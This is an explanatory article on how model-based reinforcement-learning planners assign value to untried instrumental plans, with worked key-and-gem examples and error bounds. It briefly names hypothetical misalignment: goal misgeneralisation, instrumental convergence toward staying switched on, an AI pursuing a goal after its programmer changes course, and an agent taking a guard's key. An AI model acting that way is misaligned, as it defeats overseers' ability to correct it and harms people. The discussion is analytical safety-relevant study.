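# How learned values extend to new instrumental plans in model-based planning agents

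## What a planning agent is made of

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from a numerical signal, called reward, that measures how well things have just gone. Researchers call the program an agent and call everything it acts on the environment. Some agents also learn to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan. They simulate several courses of action, score the simulated results with a learned estimate of future reward, and carry out the course with the best score. DeepMind's program MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, works this way. An agent like this can score a plan it has never carried out, even when nothing like that plan has ever earned reward. Whether the score is reliable in that case affects how capable such agents can become and how safe they are.

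Suppose an agent moves through buildings of small rooms and gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches a gem, and 0 at all other times. It trains in two kinds of building. Some have gems in open rooms. Others have keys and locked doors but no gems, and there the agent has occasionally found a key by chance, carried it to a door and unlocked an empty room. It then enters a new building with a gem behind a locked door and a key down the corridor. Will it fetch the key, even though picking one up has never led to a reward?

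That depends on which parts the agent has, and on what each part learned from the two sorts of building.

### The parts and what trains them

The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and its input is whatever the designers choose. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives some examples in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), an essay on how advanced agents of this design might go wrong: the rule could check whether somebody is pressing a button, compare the agent's printed answers with the right answers to maths problems, or run camera images through a trained classifier. In the simple case, people write the reward function, so it isn't trained, and the agent receives the numbers without access to the rule. Designers usually reward the goal and not the steps toward it. A chess program is rewarded for winning but not for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for captures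 might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The missing reward for keys is therefore normal, since most useful steps in most tasks earn no reward either.

An agent that went by the next reward alone would do badly, so the quantity it learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the next action, $r_1$ the reward for the one after that, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gem that the agent reaches on its third action adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the return, and a gem on its tenth action adds about 0.39.

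The value function, or critic, estimates the return in advance. It takes a state, meaning a description of the situation the agent is in, and gives out one number: the return to expect from there on if the agent keeps choosing actions as it does now. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write this as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi,\, s_0 = s\Big)$$

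where $\pi$ stands for the agent's way of choosing actions and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over what might happen. Value and reward can differ widely for the same state. Standing beside a gem brings no reward, but it has a high value, because the gem is one step away.

Many agents learn these estimates by temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for a state right after the agent leaves it, using the estimate for the state $s'$ that came next:

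$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent steps from a corridor square with an estimated value of 0.2 to a square beside a gem with an estimated value of 0.8. The step brings no reward, but it still raises the corridor square's estimated value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, the error is $0.72 - 0.2 = 0.52$, and the new estimate is $0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.52 = 0.252$. In the buildings with keys, the same rule changes nothing if all estimates start at zero. Every reward and every following state's value there is 0, so the value of holding a key stays at 0.

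That holds exactly for an agent that stores a separate number for every state, which is practical only in very small problems. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ positions, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, which learned by a version of this rule, could visit only a tiny fraction of them. It stored its estimates in a neural network, which tends to give similar positions similar values, and it came to rival the best human players. In any problem of that size, most of a value function's outputs are therefore estimates for states the agent has never visited.

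The world model takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state, and usually the reward as well. It learns from the difference between its prediction and what happens, so it can improve even when experience brings no reward. In the gemless buildings, where the value function got only zeros, a world model could still learn that a key opens a door. But neither part can replace the other. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) points out that learning to predict a state does not by itself establish how much future reward the state leads to.

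World models often work on a latent state, a list of numbers that another learned component produces by compressing the observation. In MuZero, as He and colleagues describe it, one function encodes the observation as a latent state. A second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third predicts a value and a set of recommended actions from any latent state, real or simulated. The value function can therefore use only the information in the latent state. *My AGI Threat Model* concludes that an agent cannot like, or plan towards, a pattern for which its world model has no concept.

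The contents of the latent state depend on how the model is trained. Some world models learn to predict the next observation, so they have to keep track of keys, which are visible. MuZero's model has only three training targets: the rewards the agent received, value estimates built from those rewards and from its own search, and the action choices of that search. In a building where every reward is 0, a key makes no difference to reward or value, so these targets do little to make the model represent it. Such an agent might walk past the key because it has no concept of keys, even if it judges gems well.

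The planner starts from the current latent state, proposes sequences of actions, and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. Each sequence's score is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards along the way and the value of the state where the simulation stops. The number of simulated steps is the horizon, and the value function estimates the rewards beyond it. A planner can be a search procedure that needs no training of its own. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of simulated actions and runs most of its simulations in the branches that look best so far.

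The last part, the policy or actor, maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. In many agents, the critic's temporal-difference errors train the policy. A positive error makes the action just taken more likely in future, and a negative error makes it less likely. MuZero trains its policy to match the choices its search made, then uses the policy to guide which branches the next search tries. This saves a lot of computation, but it can cause the search to miss plans that use the key. If picking up a key has never been useful before, the policy may give that action a low probability, and a short search may never try it.

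An agent can be trained with a world model and still not plan when it acts. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model and a critic to train a policy. The model predicts the result of every action the policy samples, whether or not the action is executed, and the critic values each predicted result. The model and critic are used only during training. Afterwards only the policy runs, so at the locked door the agent would rely on the habits it had learned rather than plan.

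### Doing without a model

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model-free agent as one that learns the best action for each state directly from interaction, without a model of the environment. Many such agents store an action value for each state and action, which is the expected return after taking that action in that state. At the locked door, the stored value of picking up the key is 0, the same as for turning round on the spot.

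The agent will get this gem only if random exploration happens to take it to the key, back to the door and through. The temporal-difference rule then begins to carry value backwards along the route, in its simplest form by one step per successful trip. If the route takes twelve actions, starting with picking up the key, that first action gains a value above zero only at the start of the twelfth trip, after eleven successful ones. Refinements speed this up a good deal, but the agent still has to make the first trip by chance.

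A planner can work out that a key is valuable without first using it to get a gem. Its world model predicts that the key will open the door and that the open door will put the gem within reach, and its value function already rates that outcome highly.

The line between model-free and model-based agents is not sharp. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that agents that learn only values implicitly encode an accurate world model if they train on a rich enough set of reward functions. They also extracted such a model from an agent that had trained only to move a simulated arm to target positions. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model did nearly as well as possible on velocity goals, which the original agent had never encountered. So a model-free agent may hold much of the knowledge that planning needs and lack only a way to plan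 with it. The theorem gives little reason to think this is true of the gem agent, which trained on a single reward function.

### Three meanings of "never rewarded"

Saying that the agent fetches the key "without reinforcement" can mean three things: that it was never rewarded for picking up a key, that it was never rewarded for the whole plan of key, door and gem, or that it was never rewarded for an outcome of this kind. These claims are easy to confuse, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

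Most actions bring no immediate reward. Almost no move in a chess game does, yet a chess program learns to value moves. Even a model-free agent can learn the value of an unrewarded action if reward has sometimes followed later. If reward has never followed the action, as with the key, the agent needs a model to work out the action's value.

An unrewarded plan is harder for the agent, which has to combine steps it has only encountered separately. There is still good reason to expect its learned values to generalise, because the plan ends in a gem, which the value function can already evaluate. The weak point is the world model. He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two small control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and found that the learned model predicted rewards less accurately the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. The agent's values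 therefore have a good chance of extending to a new plan made of well-practised steps, but less chance if the plan passes through unfamiliar states.

Now suppose the locked room holds a pearl, a kind of outcome the agent has never been rewarded for. The value function will still return a number, because a neural network returns a number for any input, and that number will depend on how closely the latent state for a pearl resembles the one for a gem. *My AGI Threat Model* notes that many different value functions fit the same history of rewards but disagree outside it. The agent's past rewards therefore give no grounds for preferring the one it learned to the others.

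Adding a world model does not by itself enable a planning agent to work out what a new outcome is worth. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) observes that the latent states of current world models are generally tied to the training task and hard to carry over to new ones. In the paper's design, the predicted reward depends only on a small symbolic part of the latent state, so the agent can adapt to new reward functions over the same symbols without further experience. But the agent does not work out these reward functions itself, so someone has to supply them.

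Reports of success on "novel" tasks therefore need careful reading. According to *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025), most research on agents that think by internal simulation trains them on problems up to a certain size and tests them on bigger ones of the same type, such as larger mazes. Passing such a test shows that an agent can find new plans, but it gives little evidence of how the agent values new kinds of outcome, because reaching the exit is worth the same in a large maze as in a small one.

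### Ends, means and plans nobody checked

Reaching the gem is a terminal goal, something the agent pursues for its own sake. Having the key is an instrumental goal, something the agent pursues because it helps bring about something else. An instrumental goal that is a step in a plan is also called a subgoal.

The agent itself may not represent the distinction between ends and means, even though an observer can draw it easily. A value function returns one number per state, and that number doesn't indicate whether the state is good in itself or good as a means. Byrnes suspects that the human brain has no built-in marker for this either, and he gives an example of what could follow for an advanced AI. A programmer wants the AI to do what the programmer wants, which includes, very much, solving climate change. If training goes perfectly, the AI works on climate change only as a means of doing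 what the programmer wants. If training goes somewhat wrong, the AI may come to pursue a solution as an end in itself, and then it has no reason to stop when the programmer has second thoughts.

Planning is useful to whoever runs the gem agent because the agent can work out that it should fetch the key without anyone having demonstrated or rewarded that trip. In a more ambitious example from Byrnes, an agent whose value function favours a better microscope works out that it first needs a smaller laser, and sets about inventing one. The same ability also produces plans that nobody has trained or checked. Testers who watch the agent collect gems in ten thousand open rooms don't find out what it would do if the key hung from a guard's belt, and the reward function in the example has no penalty for taking it. If the value function has learned a goal slightly different from the intended one, an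 error called goal misgeneralisation, the planner will pursue that goal just as competently. Some means, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal, which is the idea behind the instrumental convergence thesis.

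## How a learned value function can choose a plan never tried before

A planner scores a plan by its predicted results, so a plan with no history gets a score in the same way as a familiar one. Written out for a horizon of $H$ actions, the scoring rule is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r_t \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(z_H)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the reward that the world model predicts for action $t$ (counting from zero), $z_H$ is the latent state it predicts after the last action, and $\hat V$ is the learned value function.

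*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) uses this rule to control simulated humanoids and a real robot arm, and its planning cycle is typical. The actor proposes some action sequences. The world model predicts the latent states and rewards each would produce, and the rule uses these predictions to score the sequences. The planner then shifts its sampling towards sequences like those that scored well, and scores the new ones. When this search ends, the robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, observes its new state, and starts the cycle again.

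Discarding the rest of the plan after each action is standard practice. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) describes the same step in model predictive control, which engineers have used in chemical plants for decades, and points out that DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero has a very similar architecture. By replanning after every action, the agent replaces a prediction with a real observation and moves its horizon forward by one step.

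### The key and the door in numbers

Suppose the gem agent stands in a corridor. The locked door is one move along, and the key lies two moves past the door. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto its square, and unlocks the door by walking into it with the key. Getting the gem therefore takes six actions: three moves to the key, two back to the door, and one through the door onto the gem. The sixth action brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9.

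With a horizon of six, the whole plan fits inside the simulation. The only predicted reward comes on the sixth action, so the score is $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and the value function adds nothing to it. The world model has learned from one set of buildings that keys open doors and from another that stepping onto a gem brings reward, so the planner only has to find the sequence of actions that combines these two facts.

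With a horizon of four, the simulation stops when the agent is holding the key and is two actions from the gem. The model has predicted no reward yet, so the score is $0.9^4$ times the value of that state. The correct value is 0.9, because the reward comes on the second action from there, and the score is again 0.59. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026), a paper on highway driving, shows why the two scores have to agree: a perfect value function contains exactly the information that the planner lacks beyond its horizon. They agree only if the planner and the value function use the same discount factor.

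Now suppose the agent's value function depends only on the number of moves to the nearest gem. The agent could easily have learned such a function, because every gem in training was in an open room, where only distance mattered. The function correctly gives 0.9 to holding the key two moves from the gem. But it gives 1 to standing at the locked door without the key, because the gem is one move away. Stepping up to the door and waiting there therefore scores $0.9^4 \times 1 = 0.656$, which is higher than the 0.59 for fetching the key.

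Replanning doesn't reliably solve this problem. Once the agent is at the door, a trip to the key and back takes four moves and ends at the same door, so it also scores 0.656. This is no better than standing still, so the agent may stay there forever. A horizon of six solves the problem because waiting at the door then scores only $0.9^6 = 0.53$, while the simulated key plan reaches the gem and scores 0.59.

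The world model handles whatever is new about a plan within the horizon, but the value function has to generalise beyond it. In the example, the distance-based function gave the key plan exactly the right score, but the agent still failed because the function overrated a different plan. Search tends to pick out such overrated plans, so these errors do more harm than their average size would suggest.

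### Four conditions for success

We can expect a planning agent to fetch the key if the planner proposes the plan, the world model predicts its result correctly, the value function can take that result as input, and the value function scores it correctly. Any of these four conditions can fail separately.

**Proposing the plan.** If the agent can move in four directions or wait, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ sequences of six actions, and a computer can check them all. Most real problems have too many sequences to check, so planners sample some of them. In *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (Lowrey and colleagues, 2018), the planner that controlled a simulated humanoid used 120 sampled sequences, each 64 steps long. Sampling can work for controlling movement because a sequence that is almost right usually scores almost as well, and the planner can improve on it. The gem agent's search is harder because,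 if its value function returns 0 everywhere, only one of the 15,625 sequences scores above zero. A random sample of 500 sequences has about a 3% chance of including it.

A good value function makes the search easier, because it gives partial credit to sequences that end with the key in hand. Lowrey and colleagues saw a similar effect when their humanoid had to stand up from the floor. With a short horizon and no value function, it quickly sat up, which brought some immediate reward, but then failed to find the longer series of movements needed to stand. With a learned value function, it stood up consistently.

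The actor can make new plans harder to find. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, found that value learning can become unstable when the planner's actions differ too much from those of the actor that trains the value function. They therefore keep the planner's search close to the actions the actor would choose. The value estimates are more reliable there, but the planner becomes less likely to consider a plan that the actor would never suggest.

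**Predicting the result.** The model has a good chance of predicting the key plan's result correctly, because its training included corridors, keys, doors and gems. It was never trained on them all together, though, and errors build up over a simulation. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all six right only about 74% of the time. He and colleagues found that MuZero predicts rewards less accurately for unfamiliar behaviour, which suggests that predictions will often be less accurate for a new plan than for a familiar one of the same length. The humanoid results don't bear on this question, since Lowrey and colleagues gave their planner an accurate simulator.

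The value function takes a plan's predicted result as input. A neural network returns a number for any input, but that number can reflect a fact only if the latent state contains it. If the latent state has no trace of the key, "at the door with the key" and "at the door without it" are the same input and must get the same value, and further training of the value function alone can't separate them. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the world model can't carry information about the key from the third simulated step to the sixth. If the latent state does include the key but the value function gives it no weight, training with locked rooms can correct the mistake.

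The value function and the reward function also take different inputs. *My AGI Threat Model* gives examples of ideas that an agent with rich enough concepts could value but an ordinary reward function could never assess, such as the universe being infinite or the agent operating on its own brain to change its rewards. The agent can score a plan that involves such an idea, but the reward function cannot check whether the idea deserves its score.

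**Scoring it correctly.** This condition is too strict in one respect. The planner only compares plans, so raising every value by the same amount doesn't change its choice among plans of equal length. Even quite uneven errors can do little harm. Bertsekas illustrates this with a one-dimensional control problem, worked through here with all its constants set to 1. A controller has to bring a position $x$ to zero. At each step it chooses a push $u$, incurs a cost of $x^2 + u^2$, and moves to $x + u$. The lowest possible total cost is $1.618\,x^2$. A controller that looks one step ahead, using estimates of future cost that are twice the true values, incurs a total cost of $1.677\,x^2$, less than 4% above the minimum.

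If the same controller's value function instead assigns zero cost to the future, the controller never pushes and its total cost is infinite. Simulating one more step before applying that function lowers the cost to $1.667\,x^2$, about 3% above the minimum. A little lookahead can therefore make up for a very poor value function, at least when the model is exact and the relevant costs appear within a step or two. That much lookahead would not reach the gem agent's reward, which is six actions away.

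The condition is too weak in the other respect, because the value function must also avoid overrating the alternatives. Boyalakuntla and colleagues try to reduce this risk by training several value functions and lowering a plan's score when their values for its final state differ. Together with two other changes, this raised the average return of a simulated humanoid from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdle task. Results on both tasks varied a lot between runs, and on the other tasks the gains were smaller or the return fell. Boyalakuntla and colleagues describe this disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty, not a calibrated measure of error. The method could easily fail for the gem agent, because several value functions trained on the same open rooms might all learn to rate states by distance and so give the locked door a similarly high value.

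### What the error bounds guarantee

Several theorems limit how much an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect value function. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference, over all states, between the learned value and the true optimal value. An agent that looks only one step ahead loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return compared with the best possible behaviour. For a horizon of $H$, Lowrey and colleagues give the bound

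$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma^H \epsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expected return of the best policy and $J(\hat\pi)$ is that of the planning agent.

The bound follows from the worst case, in which the value function overestimates the final state of the chosen plan by $\epsilon$ and underestimates the final state of the best plan by $\epsilon$. The scoring rule multiplies both errors by $\gamma^H$, so one bad choice loses at most $2\gamma^H\epsilon$. The agent can repeat the mistake every $H$ steps, and summing the discounted losses gives the bound's denominator.

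This argument makes four assumptions. The world model is exact, and the planner finds the highest-scoring plan. If the environment is random, the planner chooses among rules for reacting to events, because a fixed list of actions may do worse. Finally, the agent carries out its whole plan before making a new one, because the sum counts one mistake every $H$ steps. The agents described above instead replan after every action.

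A weaker bound holds for agents that replan after each action. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that such replanning is equivalent to looking one step ahead with a value function improved by $H-1$ rounds of exact lookahead. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$. Putting the smaller error into the one-step bound gives $2\gamma^H\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a horizon of four, the loss is then at most $13.1\,\epsilon$, compared with $3.8\,\epsilon$ from the formula of Lowrey and colleagues. Efroni and colleagues warn against this kind of error, noting that not every result for one-step planning still holds when $\gamma$ is replaced with $\gamma^H$.

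Both formulas support looking further ahead, but neither is very informative about the gem agent. Its distance-based function gives the locked door a value of 1, but the true value is 0.656. This error of 0.344 is the largest in that corridor. With a horizon of four, the bound for an agent that replans after every action allows a loss of 4.5, although the best possible return is only 0.59. The bound guarantees a positive return only at a horizon of 24 or more, but a horizon of six is in fact enough. The difference matters because there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ sequences of 24 actions.

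The bound also explains little of what Lowrey and colleagues found when they scored plans using only the value function their humanoid had learned, with all other rewards removed. With a horizon of 64 steps, the humanoid still raised itself from the floor. With a horizon of one step it did badly, and they conclude that the function was "only approximate and not good everywhere". At their discount factor of 0.99, the bound with replanning falls only from $198\,\epsilon$ at one step to $105\,\epsilon$ at 64, which hardly accounts for such a difference. A likelier reason is that one step lasts 0.008 seconds, so all the available next states are nearly identical and small errors in the function determine which one is chosen. After 64 steps, the possible outcomes differ enough for the function to rank good ones above bad ones.

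They also gave the humanoid a bigger head to test the value function on bodies it had not been trained on. Performance dropped, but a longer horizon made up for some of the loss. This is direct evidence that lookahead can help when a value function is applied to something new. However, the change was mild, and the planner had a correct simulation of the new body.

With a learned world model, a longer horizon brings a cost as well. The bound of Sikchi and colleagues has separate terms for the model's error, the planner's failure to find the best plan, and the value function's error, so it covers three of the four premises:

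$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma^H \epsilon_v + \epsilon_p + 2\,C(\epsilon_m, H)}{1-\gamma^H}$$

Here $\epsilon_v$ is the value function's largest error, and $\epsilon_p$ is how far the planner's choice falls short of the best available score. The model's error, $\epsilon_m$, is the largest gap between the predicted and true probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $C$ grows with the horizon because a mistake early in a simulation affects every later step. If rewards and values are at most 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the formula multiplies each error by the following factor.

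| Horizon | Model error | Search shortfall | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 84 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Looking further ahead therefore makes the agent rely less on the value function and more on the world model. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that this helps when the value function is less accurate than the model, which they expect to be common when data is scarce. For a new plan, either could be less accurate. $\epsilon_m$ is also a maximum over all states and actions, so if the model gives zero probability to a key opening some door, and the key in fact always opens it, then $\epsilon_m$ is already 1 and the bound is useless.

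All of these results treat the value function's largest error as a known, finite number. Nobody can measure that error for states unlike any in training, and ordinary training may not keep it small. Suppose state A always leads to state B, neither brings any reward, and the form of the value function forces B's value to be twice A's. If training adjusts the function only at A and $\gamma = 0.9$, each round sets A's value to 0.9 times B's, which is 1.8 times A's old value. An initial estimate of 1 grows to 357 after ten rounds, though the true value is 0. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample of this type, in which an algorithm evaluates some states, extrapolates to the rest, and produces values that grow without limit. The paper also proves that the error stays bounded for linear value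 functions like the one above if the algorithm simulates enough steps and samples a varied enough set of states.

If $\epsilon$ is unbounded, so is the possible loss at any horizon. Designers can limit $\epsilon$ to at most 1 by forcing the value function's output into a fixed range, say 0 to 1, but the bound for the gem agent at a horizon of four then becomes 13, which again rules nothing out. Bertsekas cites a stronger result, that with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough lookahead gives optimal behaviour however large the value function's error is. This is because $\gamma^H$ eventually shrinks any finite error below the difference between the best action and the next best. The result also requires an exact model and a search that, without shortcuts, grows exponentially with the horizon.

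### Values attached to concepts

Steven Byrnes has proposed a more flexible version of this mechanism to describe the human brain and some future AI systems. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he argues that the brain constantly assesses its current thought with a single signal, which he calls valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays active, and any action it includes is likely to follow. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and generates another, partly at random. This resembles the planner's cycle of proposing, scoring and revising, except that the brain scores thoughts instead of sequences of actions.

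A thought in this sense is a combination of concepts from the world model. It can include an action, its expected results, and a way of looking at both, so the same action can appeal to or repel a person depending on how they think of it. In Byrnes's example, "I'm going to the gym" and "I'm going to the gym to get ripped" describe the same action, but the second thought includes a result the person wants. Going to the gym may also appeal to them when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and repel them when they think of it as visiting somewhere loud, cold and smelly. Byrnes concludes that going to the gym has no valence of its own, and that only particular thoughts about it do.

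The scoring rule at the start of this section assigns one score to each action sequence for a fixed starting state, model and value function. Byrnes's account has no such score, because a thought always leaves some things out, and what it leaves out can't affect its valence. Values can attach to an action as well as to its outcome, so someone who thinks of going to the shop to get milk might reject the idea because of the trip or accept it because of the milk.

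In this version, a new plan can be attractive because it is a new combination of concepts, some of which already have learned values. Byrnes describes someone who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater. The climb isn't pleasant, but the thought that drives it is "I'm getting a sweater", so the expected warmth counts in its favour. An agent of this kind could find "get the key, then the gem" attractive the first time it had the thought, because the thought includes the gem. It wouldn't need to simulate each move or plan over a fixed number of steps, because a single thought can connect an action today to a result next year.

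The four premises still apply. The agent has to come up with the thought, and the key has to actually lead to the gem. A loosely conceived plan makes that connection harder to check, because "then I'll have the gem" can skip the step that would fail.

Byrnes supports the account mainly with everyday examples and general facts about learning in the brain. The examples show that framing affects motivation, but other theories could explain that too. He also says it should sound almost tautological that people do what has positive valence, so observing what people do can't test that part of the account. Applying the account to AI is even more speculative. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes the systems he has in mind as a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, with safety properties closer to MuZero's than to a language model's.

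A technical objection to the idea that each concept has its own value is that a neural network would more naturally compute one value from the whole latent state, as MuZero does. Byrnes accepts this and falls back on the weaker claim that the same camera images can get different values depending on how the world model interprets them. For example, it might interpret a person at a blackboard as differentiating both sides of an equation or as just writing funny symbols. The weaker claim is true of any agent whose value function works on a learned latent state.

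Even the weaker claim matters for plans nobody has checked. Suppose again that the key hangs from a guard's belt and the agent has learned to dislike stealing. If its world model represents the plan as "pick up the key", the dislike may have no effect, because nothing in the predicted state counts as theft. If the model represents the same movements as "take the guard's key", the plan may score badly enough for the agent to look for another.

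## How the steps of a plan get their value

When Steven Byrnes got his first smartphone, he sometimes took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. His thought was roughly "I'm going to pull out my phone and then check Twitter", and only the second half appealed to him. After a while he began to take the phone out without knowing why. Taking it out had started as instrumental behaviour, something he did only as a means, and had become an instrumental preference, a learned liking for the means itself.

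Byrnes attributes the change to credit assignment, the process that determines which concepts gain or lose value after a reward. As a first approximation, he thinks the brain credits whatever thought is active at the time. Reaching for the phone came just before each pleasant look at Twitter, so the reaching got some of the credit.

While a means still leads to its end, an observer can't easily tell whether an agent pursues it only for that end or has also stored a value for it. The difference shows when the end disappears. Suppose we remove every gem from the gem agent's buildings, and its world model learns this. If the key appealed to the agent only because simulated trips ended at a gem, the appeal vanishes at once. But suppose the agent has also stored a value of 0.81 for holding the key, which was correct when the gem was three actions away. With a learning rate of 0.1, each trip without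 a gem removes only a tenth of the remaining value, even if the agent already values everything after the key at 0. The agent has to pick up the key 22 times before the stored value falls by nine tenths.

### Three ways to choose a step

In the simplest case, a step is worth taking because it is part of a plan with a good score. The gem agent fetches the key because the simulated sequence ends at a gem. It stores nothing about keys, so it has no stored value for them that could go out of date. However, the agent must repeat the computation each time it plans, and it cannot consider outcomes beyond the planning horizon. Planning six actions ahead gave the agent 15,625 sequences to check, and planning ten ahead would give it almost ten million.

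Alternatively, the step can gain a value of its own. This happens slowly when the agent learns from real experience, because the simplest temporal-difference rule moves value back only one step per successful trip.

Dyna, a method that Richard Sutton published in 1991, speeds this up with imagined experience. After each real action, the agent uses its world model to generate several further transitions and updates its values as if these had really happened. If the gem agent works backwards from the gem with a learning rate of 1, six imagined updates give the states along its route their correct values: 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. An agent whose model is already right about keys, doors and gems can make all six updates before its first trip, so even a stored value doesn't require that reward has ever followed the step.

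Choosing an action from stored values takes little computation, since the agent only has to look one step ahead and compare. Stored values also have no fixed horizon, because every update can carry value one step further back. But the imagined transitions have to be right. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learned model run for many steps often produces states that could never occur. As a result, this kind of planning often does worse than model-free learning while using much more memory and computation. A bad simulation also does longer-lasting damage than it would in a planner that discards its simulations, because its effect stays in the value function.

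A third option is to make the step an explicit subgoal. A high-level planner decides that the agent should get the key, and a lower-level planner or policy works out the movements. Lo and colleagues value such subgoals by planning over them directly:

$$\tilde v(g) = \max_{g'}\big[\,\tilde r(g,g') + \tilde\Gamma(g,g')\,\tilde v(g')\,\big]$$

Here $\tilde r(g,g')$ is the discounted reward the agent expects on the way from subgoal $g$ to subgoal $g'$. The factor $\tilde\Gamma(g,g')$ is its chance of reaching $g'$, discounted for the time it takes. For the gem agent, the reward comes on the third action after it picks up the key, so the key is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The key is three actions from the start, so the agent discounts that value by $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and gets a score of $0.729 \times 0.81 = 0.59$. The full simulation gave the same score, but took six steps instead of two jumps. With ten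 subgoals spaced fifty actions apart, the agent could plan five hundred actions ahead.

A drawback is that something has to choose good subgoals. In these experiments the researchers supplied the subgoals and pretrained the models of how to reach them. An agent that always heads for a subgoal may also take a detour, because the best route might not pass through any of them. Lo and colleagues therefore had their agent use the subgoal values as hints for an ordinary learner, which remains free to find a better route, instead of having it head for the most promising subgoal nearby.

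One test of the hints used a maze of four rooms, with a reward only at the exit and subgoals at the doorways and the exit. After one episode of random wandering, a simple temporal-difference learner with the hints had changed its estimates for all the actions it had tried, while without them it had changed only its estimate for the last action before the exit. In a further test, a stronger learner found the best route much faster with the hints. The hints also helped in a game of steering a ball around obstacles, but very badly placed subgoals made performance worse.

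Agents can combine planning with stored values. In the discussion under *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes describes putting on his shoes to go and buy candy. At first, he is motivated by imagining himself eating the candy ten minutes later. After many such trips, he puts on the shoes because his brain has stored the idea that something good will follow. He sees a continuum between these cases, since a person can also plan towards a situation that has a high stored value but brings no immediate reward. A planner with a short horizon plans this way at every decision.

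### The microscope and the smaller laser

Byrnes argues that once the agent in his microscope example works out that it needs a smaller laser, it also needs some mechanism to mark the laser as valuable. He gives this as one reason to expect advanced agents to keep updating their value functions after deployment.

If a microscope is worth 10 to the agent, and a smaller laser would raise the chance of getting it from zero to 60%, the laser is worth 6, ignoring its cost and the delay. But the agent may not need to store this number. While it is considering "build a smaller laser and then the microscope" as a single thought, the microscope is part of that thought, so the score of the whole plan is enough.

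Suppose an agent wants to build a microscope that needs a laser. The laser needs a new crystal, the crystal needs a better furnace, and the furnace needs a steadier power supply. When the agent compares two power supplies, the microscope is still several inventions away. The agent can't simulate that far ahead, and it may not be thinking about microscopes. Unless some of the microscope's value has already carried over to the power supply by other means, the agent has no reason to prefer one power supply to the other.

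Plan scoring is enough when the goal lies within the planning horizon, the model is reliable that far ahead, and the agent has time to search. Otherwise the agent needs stored values for the intermediate steps. Stored values also save effort when the same means is useful repeatedly. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, suggests that this is why evolution let animals value things that are only means. Money leads to good things in most contexts, so a person who seeks money for itself can skip much planning.

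But the agent could store this information outside its value function, in a list recording that the power supply is for the furnace, the furnace is for the crystal, and so on up to the microscope. Byrnes's example shows only that the laser's importance has to persist somehow, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A commenter on his essay also doubted that advanced agents would need to keep learning after deployment, and suggested that varied training beforehand and a separate memory could be enough.

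How the agent stores a step's value matters when circumstances change. If another laboratory delivers a better microscope tomorrow, the smaller laser is worth nothing to this agent. If the agent has kept a list, it can delete the whole chain, but if it has stored only a 6 for "smaller laser", it will keep wanting one until further learning lowers the number.

### When a value becomes a reward

A good value function should give high values to states that are means to a goal. Standing at the door with the key has a value of 1, because the gem is one action away. A planner uses that value only once per simulated plan.

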